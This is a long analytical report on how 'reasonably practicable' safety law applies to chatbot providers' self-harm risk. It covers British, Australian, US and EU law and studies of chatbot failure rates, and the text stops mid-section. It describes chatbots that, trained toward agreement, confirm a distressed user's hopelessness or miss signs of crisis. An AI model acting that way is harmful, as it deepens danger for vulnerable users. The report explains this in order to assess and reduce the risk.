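# Judging whether a chatbot's self-harm risk has been reduced as far as reasonably practicable

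## What "reasonably practicable" means, and what the chatbot risk is

British and Australian safety law limits many duties to protect people from harm to what is "reasonably practicable". A company under such a duty must take every available safeguard unless it is impossible or, under the British test, its burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so some danger may remain. The phrase appears throughout the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Britain's main safety statute, and inspectors apply it to factories, railways and nuclear plants.

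Chatbots, programs that answer a user's messages in ordinary language, raise the same question. Some of their users are thinking of injuring or killing themselves. A provider can train its model to answer these users carefully, run software that looks for signs of crisis, restrict what children can use, or pay staff to step in. However much it has done, it can usually do more, and the standard determines when it may stop. Safety regulators use the term "duty holder" for the person or company under the duty, which for a chatbot is usually the provider.

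### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board, is about the roof of a coal mine. According to CASCAIDr's short case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to secure every tunnel that miners travelled through against falls from the roof and walls. The owner could escape civil liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith said that this meant weighing the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if they can show a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace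 safety regulator, quotes both passages to its inspectors and calls Edwards the key case.

Asquith described "reasonably practicable" as a narrower term than "physically possible". A chatbot provider could have a clinician read every message before any reply went out, but it is not required to do so merely because it can.

The test is also weighted in favour of safety. If C is the sacrifice and B is the value of the risk reduction, a company using ordinary cost-benefit analysis adopts a measure only if B is larger than C. Under Edwards, it must adopt the measure unless C is larger than D × B, where D, the disproportion factor, is greater than one. So a safeguard can be compulsory even when the sacrifice exceeds the calculated value of the risk reduction. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a primer for new staff, gives two extreme cases: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is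 obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most real decisions lie between these extremes, and HSE has no formula for D. HSE believes D should rise with the risk, but concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point.

A company's ability to pay is also irrelevant, so a start-up and a large company face the same standard. If several options pass the test, HSE expects the duty holder to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if a slightly less protective one would be much cheaper.

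Some lawyers and judges dispute the word "gross". The lawyers Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that Asquith found too little evidence of either risk or sacrifice, so the court never did his computation. A few years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, none of the House of Lords judges used the phrase "gross disproportion", and three preferred an older test that asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate". The UK Supreme Court considered a set of claims over deafness caused by noisy work in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Lord Mance, who found for the employers, called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute's words. Elliott and Appleby conclude that the gross disproportion test has no basis in law or logic.

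They may be right about what an appeal court would eventually say, but the regulators have not changed their position. The rail regulator, ORR, restated gross disproportion in *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), and the nuclear regulator, ONR, did so in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025). A provider that plans on the milder reading is relying on a ruling that no court has yet made.

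Those two titles contain the field's two abbreviations. SFAIRP, "so far as is reasonably practicable", is the wording of the statute. Engineers and risk specialists usually say ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which ORR avoids because the term is not in the 1974 Act. HSE treats the two as requiring the same tests, and the choice between them matters only in drafting legal documents. ONR summarises the tests as two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done it?

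### Three bands of risk, and what is left over

An assessor can use this weighing to decide whether to add the next safeguard, but not whether the activity is too dangerous to run at all. For that, HSE uses a second framework, set out in 2001 in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, that sorts risks into three bands.

Unacceptable risks are at the top. HSE would rule these out whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or has exceptional reasons to continue. Tolerable risks are in the middle. People put up with these for the activity's benefits, on the understanding that someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom. They are comparable to the risks people ignore in daily life, and inspectors do not usually press for further reductions.

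HSE gives rough boundaries for risks of death. A chance of one in a million per year separates broadly acceptable from tolerable. The upper limit of the tolerable band is one in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, who bear such a risk because society at large gains from the activity. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". It is reviewing its 2001 guidance for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it had no intention of changing the principles behind the bands.

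The bands are separate from the legal duty. ONR says that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable, and that it can be broadly acceptable even though the duty holder has yet to show that it did everything reasonably practicable. A provider that calculates a tiny average risk per user would therefore still have to show this.

Averages also mislead when the risk is concentrated in one group. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in the home, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, was about one in 1.5 million, well inside HSE's lowest band. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because the danger fell on tenants, often young, whose landlords skipped cheap safety checks. Similarly, most of a chatbot's many millions of users will never be at risk in a conversation, and counting them makes the average much lower than the risk to those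 who are. HSE therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed, and uses several where different groups face different dangers. For a chatbot, one of them might be a fifteen-year-old who talks to it every night.

Some risk always remains after the chosen safeguards are in place, and engineers call this the residual risk. HSE tells its recruits that harm will sometimes occur even where a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and admits that many people find this uncomfortable. Even so, not every residual risk is acceptable. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) write about autonomous robots, but their conditions also apply well to chatbots. The residual risk must have credible limits, the decision to tolerate it must be publicly justified, and the judgement must stay open to revision. The researchers also ask who bears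 the risk and whether those people had any say in it, which matters when they are in crisis.

A death is some evidence of a breach, but does not by itself prove one. In R v Chargot, a prosecution of employers that reached the House of Lords in 2008, Lord Hope reasoned that when someone is injured at work "the facts will speak for themselves", meaning that on the face of it the employer has failed to ensure safety, according to the trade magazine SHP. The employer can still defend itself by showing that it did all that was reasonably practicable. Lord Hope had workplace accidents in mind, and suicide usually has several causes, so it is harder to infer a failure by the provider from a user's death. The absence of deaths also proves little, because ONR counts a foreseeable possibility of harm as a risk whether or not anyone has yet been harmed.

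### How a chatbot can raise or lower the risk

HSE separates a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, from a risk, which combines the likelihood of the harm with its size. Here the hazard is a conversation between a program that is always available and a person who may be in danger. The person's distress often began elsewhere, but it still belongs in the assessment because HSE includes risks from outside causes wherever the duty holder can reduce the consequences.

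A chatbot can do harm most directly by supplying dangerous information, which may make a suicide attempt more likely or more deadly. Users can disguise requests for this information as research or fiction.

Encouragement, by contrast, can build up over a conversation. Developers commonly train the language model, the software behind the chatbot, on people's ratings of its answers, which tends to favour agreement. When a user insists that nothing will ever improve, the agreeable reply is to confirm it. The model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so after twenty such messages, each new reply builds on the earlier confirmations.

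A chatbot can also cause harm by carrying on as normal. Someone asking for help with a job application may mention, halfway through, that their family would be better off without them. If the chatbot only returns a polished application, it has missed the sign. Assessors can call this a failing reply, meaning one that falls short of the stated clinical or company standard for a user at risk, even though it says nothing harmful.

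The slowest route to harm may not involve any bad replies. Over months, a user may come to confide in a chatbot instead of friends or family, particularly a companion chatbot designed to simulate a personal relationship. Each conversation can be kind and sensible while fewer and fewer people are left who might notice a crisis.

The same chatbot can also lower the risk. It is available in the middle of the night, and some people will type what they would not say aloud. A calm reply can help them through a bad hour, suggest a friend to call or give them the number of a crisis line. The chatbot that says least is therefore not necessarily the safest.

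HSE wrote a rule about fumes that also fits chatbots. An extractor fan protects workers by blowing fumes outside, where the public may breathe them. Because the hazard is the same, HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the fan's benefit. A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide will prevent some failing replies, but it will also cut off some people whom the next reply would have steered towards help. An assessor has to subtract that harm from the benefit. The same applies to false alarms, where a safeguard reacts to a user who is not at risk, if they teach people to hide what they feel. ONR likewise expects operators of nuclear sites to consider the new risks a safety measure creates when it activates needlessly.

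### Where a safeguard can sit

A deployed chatbot is more than a model, and a safeguard can act at any of several layers.

The innermost layer is training, in which developers adjust the model with examples and feedback until it tends to refuse dangerous requests and answer distress with care. Training influences every reply but doesn't guarantee a safe one, and a company that has built its product on someone else's model may have little power to change it. The next layer is automatic detectors, separate programs that score messages or replies for signs of danger. When a score passes a threshold, the system can block a reply, display a crisis line or hand the conversation to a more cautious model. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but also sets off more false alarms.

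The next place to reduce risk is product design, which includes whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, plays a lover or a friend, sends messages inviting the user back, or ever suggests a break. These choices most affect the slow route to self-harm through isolation, which a detector reading one message at a time can hardly catch. The user's account allows for age checks and parental controls, and its history may show a decline over weeks. People outside the chat, including crisis-line staff, the company's human reviewers, parents and a contact the user has named in advance, are the only ones who can check on the user in person.

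An assessor who examines only the finished product will miss part of this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers for basing safety arguments on tests at release. They observe that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. They write about catastrophic misuse and deception by advanced models, but the criticism applies equally to a companion chatbot whose makers first chose a clingy personality and later added a detector to contain it. ONR similarly ranks eliminating a hazard first, then reducing it, then controlling or mitigating what is left.

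The provider does not have to put a measure in every layer, and HSE warns its staff against demanding more and more barriers regardless of cost. But HSE also says that a measure that costs too much across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is highest. For example, a provider could not have a clinician read every conversation, but it may be reasonably practicable for trained staff to read the small share that a detector has marked as urgent.

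### The order of the judgement

The first step is to identify the legal duty, because the legislation determines which risks count and whether the Edwards test applies. The second is to assess the size of the risk, which determines how much weight cost can carry. The third is to look at good practice. In most industries the inquiry ends there, because inspectors compare what a company does with measures they already accept as meeting the standard. HSE wrote the detailed guidance listed in *Expert guidance on risk management* partly for unusual activities where good practice is not yet established. For a new technology, HSE expects the duty holder to follow whatever good practice exists and then ask what else would reduce the risk.

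The report next covers the safeguards and what each one achieves, then how to weigh any that the provider has left out. It ends with who has to prove that the provider did enough, or that it did not, and who loses when the evidence is missing.

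## Find out which legal duty applies

Australia is the clearest example of a country where the law already uses the words "reasonably practicable" for chatbot providers, though the phrase limits only a few of their duties. Most other jurisdictions use different words. Which rules apply usually depends more on where the users are than on where the company is. The Australian rules, for example, apply to any service so far as it reaches people in Australia. A companion chatbot sold worldwide therefore has to meet several tests at once, and only some of them allow an argument about cost.

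### Australia's codes on age-restricted material

In Australia, industry associations draft a code for each part of the online industry. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers the code if it gives the community appropriate safeguards, and providers must then comply. One set of codes deals with material unsuitable for children and has applied to chatbot services since 9 March 2026. The general terms shared by these codes, eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), define "self-harm material" as age-restricted material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, deliberate self-injury or an eating disorder.

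A reply that supplies dangerous information or encourages a user to self-harm can fall within that definition. A chatbot that polishes a job application but misses the sign of distress has failed the user, but it has not produced self-harm material. A companion chatbot that gradually replaces someone's friends has not produced it either. The codes are mainly about children, meaning anyone under 18. They offer a suicidal adult little beyond information, complaints channels and some optional tools.

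A stand-alone chatbot usually counts as a "designated internet service", a broad class of websites and apps covered by Schedule 6, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). The schedule's "high impact generative AI" category covers services that people can use to generate restricted material, and the schedule gives companion chatbots as an example. The provider must assess the risk that Australian children will generate self-harm material on the service. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3.

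Clause 10A lists 18 measures for these services, but the phrase "technically feasible and reasonably practicable" qualifies only one of them. That measure, 10.1, requires a Tier 1 provider to check users' ages by appropriate methods and to keep children out of the service or away from the restricted material. A separate sentence requires the provider to test and monitor those checks, without the qualifier. Clause 10B, which covers generative services that also give access to self-harm material from elsewhere, uses the phrase once, in measure 10.19, also for age checks and access controls. Clause 7 lists 24 measures for services outside the generative AI category, and its only qualified duty, in measure 7.1, also concerns age checks and access controls.

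The other measures in those clauses are not limited to what is "reasonably practicable". Under measure 10.2, a Tier 2 provider may check ages as in 10.1. Alternatively, it may run systems that prevent the service from generating restricted material, test its models regularly and fix what the tests reveal. The phrase "reasonably practicable" does not appear in this second option, in the duty to have enough skilled staff to oversee safety, or in the Tier 1 duty to look for protective features before making a change likely to raise the risk to children significantly.

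Oddly, clause 10A does not expressly require a Tier 1 chatbot, the riskier kind, to stop producing self-harm material. If the provider keeps children out, adults may still receive this material, although separate Australian standards on unlawful material may apply to the most extreme content.

An unqualified duty under these codes is not absolute. The shared terms require each provider to be able to show that its steps are reasonable, given the risk, users' rights, and the provider's size, maturity and capacity. Under these terms, taking no steps may sometimes be appropriate. The British approach differs by treating a company's ability to pay as irrelevant.

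### How eSafety reads the phrase

*Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the regulator eSafety's guidance to industry, explains the terms "technically feasible" and "reasonably practicable". A measure is technically feasible if current technology makes it possible, whatever it costs. If a measure is feasible, the provider then asks whether it is reasonably practicable. This second test is objective. The provider must do what a reasonable person in its position would do, and must balance the burden of the measure against the severity of the risks and harms to users. It should also consider whether the measure is proportionate to the risk and likely to achieve its purpose.

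eSafety makes an allowance for small companies. It might be technically feasible for a start-up to build its service so that it can compare files with a list of known abuse images, but not reasonably practicable while its user base is small and the risk of harm is low. The example depends on both conditions. A new companion chatbot with only a few thousand users, most of them lonely teenagers, would meet the first and probably fail the second.

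In this explanation, eSafety does not mention gross disproportion or a disproportion factor like the British one. A provider could read the guidance as calling for an even balance, with a factor of one, and eSafety could reply that severe harm weighs heavily in any balance. For a risk of death, the two readings may lead to the same decision more often than the wording suggests, but a provider should not assume that the Edwards test applies.

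The guidance also fails to separate qualified from unqualified duties clearly. eSafety lists preventing restricted AI output, citing measure 10.2, among the requirements that have an exception for steps that are not technically feasible and reasonably practicable, but measure 10.2 contains no such exception. A provider would be unwise to rely on the guidance alone, because its legal duties come from the code, though eSafety might find it awkward to penalise a company for following eSafety's own guidance.

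A service also leaves the high impact generative AI category if its controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". eSafety considers the consequences of such material almost always significant, so in practice the likelihood of generating it must be very low. It says that even general-purpose services that clearly prohibit the material typically carry some risk that people will get round the safeguards. For general-purpose models, eSafety recommends controls on the training data, the user's messages and the model's replies.

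A chatbot that falls outside the category is still covered by the code. The provider must still assess its risk unless another exemption applies, and clause 7 then determines the provider's duties. If the result is Tier 3, the provider has few duties beyond telling eSafety about changes that would significantly alter the risk of children generating self-harm material. Companies that supply models for other businesses to build into their products may also be in a category with lighter duties, which is automatically Tier 3. If the chatbot is a feature of a social media or messaging service, separate codes apply, with the same test of immateriality.

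eSafety can direct a provider that has broken a code to comply, and can seek a civil penalty if the provider ignores the direction. At December 2025 rates, the maximum penalty for a corporation was A$49.5 million. eSafety generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents, and one harmful reply does not by itself put a provider in breach. The provider should still record its reasoning, because eSafety can ask it to report any measures it found impracticable and what it did instead.

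### The Australian duty that is due to follow

These codes may not last long. On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a bill creating a "digital duty of care" for online services. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the bill covers providers of AI chatbots. Taylor's *Digital duty of care laws* (2026) reports that individuals will be able to claim damages when a platform fails in that duty.

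The September exposure draft, Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), came much closer to traditional safety law than the codes do. Its section 26 would have required anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 25H told the provider to weigh:

- how likely the harm is and how serious it might be;
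- what the provider knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways to reduce it;
- whether suitable ways to reduce it are available;
- after all that, the cost and the effect on privacy, including whether either is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Most of this follows section 18 of Australia's model law on workplace health and safety. The part about privacy is new, and it matters for chatbots because several safeguards involve reading or storing intimate conversations. The draft also protected adults from material or conduct that encourages or instructs people to take their own lives or harm themselves. Some duties had no practicability limit. The provider had to assess its risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could add new ones, and take effective measures as necessary.

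It is less clear what Parliament enacted. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) describes a duty to take "reasonable steps" against foreseeable harm, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. That wording may loosely paraphrase the draft's test or reflect a real change to it. The bill's text certainly changed after September. The November inquiry report, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), discusses the "clarity of the standard" in section 26. It also discusses cost and privacy under section 26A, whereas the draft covered them in section 25H. A provider should take the test from the Act and treat the draft as evidence of what the government wanted.

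One amendment addresses harm that develops gradually, which the codes do not cover. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house voted to require services to protect children from chatbots designed to imitate emotional closeness and encourage users to rely on them instead of on other people. The amendment would still allow children to use chatbots.

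Under the September draft, the new duty would start a year after the bill received royal assent, and the industry codes would end at the same time. If the Act keeps that timetable, the codes will govern chatbots until late 2027.

### Britain's gap for stand-alone chatbots

The main safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 require "proportionate" measures rather than "reasonably practicable" ones. Under section 10, services that let users share content must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide. Under section 12, services that children are likely to use must have proportionate systems designed to keep children from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury.

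What is proportionate depends in particular on the findings of the service's own risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. Considering size and capacity again departs from Edwards, since a small company may be able to justify doing less than a large one. The Act also does not require anyone to favour safety when cost and benefit are close. Still, the duties include mitigating the risk of harm "effectively", so a cheap measure that barely works would be hard to defend as proportionate to a serious risk.

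A more basic question is whether the Act applies at all. It mainly regulates search services and "user-to-user" services, where one user can encounter what another has generated or shared. Someone who talks only to a company's chatbot encounters no other user. The Act can treat a bot as a user, but not if the provider controls it. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that the Act covers services where people share chatbot output with each other or make chatbot characters for others to talk to. It also covers tools that search several websites or databases. The Act does not cover a simple companion app with none of these features, unless the app can generate pornography, which has separate rules.

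Whether the duty applies therefore depends on features that have little to do with self-harm risk. Two companion chatbots could give a fifteen-year-old the same reply, but the duty would apply only to the one with a page for sharing characters.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close this gap by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations. This power puts no duty on a provider until ministers use it. An assessor therefore has to check which regulations are in force on the date of the assessment, and whether they cover only illegal content or also lawful content that is harmful to children. This matters because much of what harms a suicidal teenager breaks no criminal law. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gave ministers a separate power over children's access to online services.

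Law firms disagree about whether the Crime and Policing Act also created a criminal offence aimed at chatbots. This affects the whole assessment because an offence could bind a provider without any regulations under the new power, and might leave no room for weighing cost. Briefings on a bill can also describe clauses that were later dropped. Only the enacted sections and their commencement dates can settle the question, so a provider should have its lawyers check them before relying on either account.

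An older offence, in section 184 of the Online Safety Act, makes it a crime to encourage or assist another person's serious self-harm, but the prosecution must prove that the accused intended to do so. A company does not meet that test merely by training its model carelessly.

### Could the 1974 Act reach a chatbot provider?

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires every employer to conduct its undertaking in a way that ensures, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it does not expose non-employees to health or safety risks.

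Read literally, section 3 fits a chatbot provider quite well. The company is an employer, running the chatbot is part of its undertaking, and the users are people the undertaking may affect. The courts have also read the section broadly. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993) the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger is enough, so the prosecution does not have to show that anyone was hurt. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996) the House of Lords held that an employer's undertaking can include work done by contractors, which would make it harder for a provider to blame an outside moderation firm. HSE has also used section 3 to prosecute an Essex mental health trust over suicides.

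A prosecution would still face considerable obstacles. The Act's general duties apply in Great Britain, but many providers design, train and run their models abroad. A prosecutor would have to show that the company conducted the relevant part of its undertaking in Britain, and a London sales office might not be enough to prove that. The hospital case is also an imperfect precedent, because the trust controlled the building and had taken the patients into its care, whereas a chatbot user is usually at home and the provider may not know their name. A court would also have to accept that a conversation poses the kind of risk the section covers. The words "health or safety" don't rule that out, but the argument appears to be untested.

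HSE's priorities may matter more than either point. It generally leaves public safety to a specialist regulator where there is one, and for online services that is Ofcom. HSE has less reason to hold back where Ofcom's powers don't cover a chatbot, but it would still have to decide to spend its inspectors' time on it. Local authorities could act too, because they enforce the Act in most offices and their inspectors can prosecute. A bereaved family in England and Wales would need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to start a prosecution, and section 47 of the Act prevents it from suing for a breach of section 3.

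A prosecution is therefore possible but unlikely. A provider with engineers and managers in Britain has more reason to plan for one than a company with only users there, and should apply the full Edwards test, which is usually stricter about cost than the proportionality test in the Online Safety Act.

### Protocols in America, acceptable risk in Europe

California and New York regulate companion chatbots directly, and they protect adults as well as children.

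California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line when they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must publish the protocol's details on their websites and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Users injured by a violation can sue.

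SB 243 makes no exception for cost, so in that respect it is stricter than anything in the Edwards line of cases. But it requires much less. Once an operator has a protocol with the required contents, the law does not make it keep looking for the next worthwhile safeguard. A court might find that a protocol which plainly fails to prevent anything is not one "for preventing" self-harm content, but the statute sets no success rate from which an operator could work out how effective its protocol must be.

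New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires an AI companion to contain a protocol to take "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. The protocol must exist, and the efforts must be reasonable. This standard resembles ordinary negligence more than Edwards, because the operator must do what is reasonable and the law does not expressly give safety extra weight. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to US$15,000 a day.

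The two states also define a companion differently. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's includes systems that are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. A general assistant with a warm manner and a long memory may well meet California's definition, whatever its maker calls it, unless one of the law's exceptions applies, such as the one for customer service bots.

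Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to adopt measures such that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also use design to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "as far as technically feasible". Article 9 therefore combines a test of tolerable risk with a duty to reduce risk, which HSE keeps separate, and it has no express exception for a design change that is feasible but very expensive. It is less clear who decides what is acceptable, though in the first instance the provider does.

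However, most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. The category covers certain regulated products and a list of uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring but not companionship. A therapy chatbot could qualify as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A companion that infers emotions from the sound of the user's voice could qualify as an emotion recognition system, but the definition requires biometric data, so one that infers them from typed words would not. The start date also needs checking because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. The Act's ban on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm applies to any chatbot, and a provider cannot use cost as a defence.

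Whether the provider of a stand-alone companion chatbot must pay trained staff to read the conversations that a detector marks as urgent depends on which law applies. Under section 3, it would have to pay unless the sacrifice were grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. In New York, the question would be whether reasonable efforts include such staff. California's statute does not require them if the rest of the protocol is in place. The Australian code requires enough skilled people to oversee the service, but has no provision on reading a user's messages during a crisis. The Online Safety Act might not apply. A provider that wants one policy for all its users will have to base it on the strictest test it realistically faces.

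| Law | Wording of the test | Who is covered | How demanding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian code, measures 7.1, 10.1 and 10.19 | Age checks and access controls "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable" | Tier 1 services, to protect under-18s | Medium. Burden is balanced against severity, with no mention of gross disproportion |
| Australian code, measure 10.2, second option | Systems that "prevent" restricted output | Tier 2 generative AI services that do not check ages, to protect under-18s | High on paper, but the shared terms ask only for reasonable steps |
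| Australian digital duty of care, September 2026 draft | A safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Online services, including AI services; users of all ages for self-harm | High. Gross disproportion is part of the weighing, but the enacted test may differ |
| Online Safety Act 2023 (UK) | "Proportionate" measures or systems | User-to-user and search services; many stand-alone chatbots fall outside | Medium. The provider's size and capacity count |
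| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 3 (Britain) | No exposure to risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Employers conducting their undertaking in Great Britain; anyone it may affect | High. Gross disproportion applies, but a prosecution is unlikely |
| SB 243 (California) | A protocol "for preventing" self-harm content | Operators of companion chatbots; users of all ages | Strict but narrow. No cost exception, and no duty to seek further safeguards |
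| New York companion law | A protocol to take "reasonable efforts" | Operators of AI companions; users of all ages | Medium. Ordinary reasonableness |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Providers of high-risk systems; most chatbots fall outside | High where it applies. Design must reduce risk as far as technically feasible |

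## Estimate the risk that remains

Most of these laws tie a provider's duty to the size of the risk. Once a chatbot is running with some safeguards, what matters is the residual risk, which an assessor can set out as a chain:

added harm = (N × f × h) − (N × (1 − f) × b)

N is the number of users at risk over a period such as a year, and f is the share of them who get a failing reply. A failing reply raises a user's chance of self-harm by h, and a good reply lowers it by b. The formula gives the harm that failing replies cause minus the harm that good replies prevent.

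Companies and researchers have roughly measured N and f. The evidence on h and b consists of surveys, case reports and a few short experiments, none of which gives a number an assessor could put into the formula.

The estimate also needs to specify its units, because failure rates per reply, per conversation and per user can differ enormously for the same chatbot. Suppose 1% of conversations with at-risk users contain a failing reply, and an at-risk user has 50 conversations in a year. If the failures are independent, the user's chance of getting at least one failing reply that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. In practice the failures probably cluster, since a user whose way of talking leads to one failing reply is likely to get another.

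### How many users are at risk

The best-known estimate of N comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly number of people at roughly 1.2 million.

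OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed guides to the signs of risk, asking outside clinicians to review them, and estimating how often the signs appear in real traffic. Rare events are hard to count this way. If a detector caught 90% of at-risk users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. Almost nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. It did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so outsiders cannot correct the 0.15% figure for those errors.

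That figure could also be too low because it leaves out users who only hint. Trained staff miss such people too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

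A weekly figure also understates the number at risk over a year, because different people are at risk in different weeks. With a stable set of users, the yearly share is between 0.15% (if the same people are counted every week) and 7.8% (if nobody is counted twice). OpenAI could use its own records to narrow that range.

Peart and colleagues were still citing the 0.15% figure in November 2026. An assessor should treat it as a year-old estimate for one product and ask the provider for a current one. It is a poor guide to companion chatbots, which may attract lonelier users. For harm that develops slowly through isolation, the relevant figure is OpenAI's separate estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is also 0.15%. There is some overlap between the two groups.

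### How often the chatbot fails them

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. If a reply passes whenever it points the user to outside help, current chatbots hardly ever fail at the first disclosure. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each referral, up to ten in all, and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply.

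The chatbots diverged after the user first refused outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. But Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal. A strict assessor could fail either pattern. Nepal and colleagues regard the right response to a refusal as an open question, so no single rate from their data can be treated as the definitive failure rate.

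Most people in trouble don't say so in one clear sentence. Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested how chatbots respond when the signs of distress are spread across a conversation. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday matters, such as what to cook, and added five signs of distress. One version put all five in the last message, and the other spread them out, one every fifth message. The team ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models, using nine scenarios that covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness.

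Two experienced mental health support workers decided how strong a reply each scenario needed, on a scale from no acknowledgement to putting safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and where they differed the researchers used the lower standard.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
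| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers barely changed their expectations when the signs were spread out, but four of the six models nearly stopped meeting those expectations. The failure rate depends just as much on the standard used. With the signs spread out, GPT-5.5 failed 97% of the time by the support workers' standard and 29% if any suggestion of support was enough.

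The study tests whether a chatbot notices someone who has not yet said what is wrong, which is an earlier step than responding to a stated crisis. These percentages are therefore not failure rates for suicidal users. None of the signs amounted to a stated crisis, and two of the three subjects were psychosis and domestic abuse. Another Claude model graded the replies, which might suggest bias because a Claude model came top. However, one of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing how the signs had arrived and agreed closely with the grader.

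For users openly in crisis, the closest evidence is a test by Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each character appeared at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the chatbots' public interfaces. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or helping with a suicide plan.

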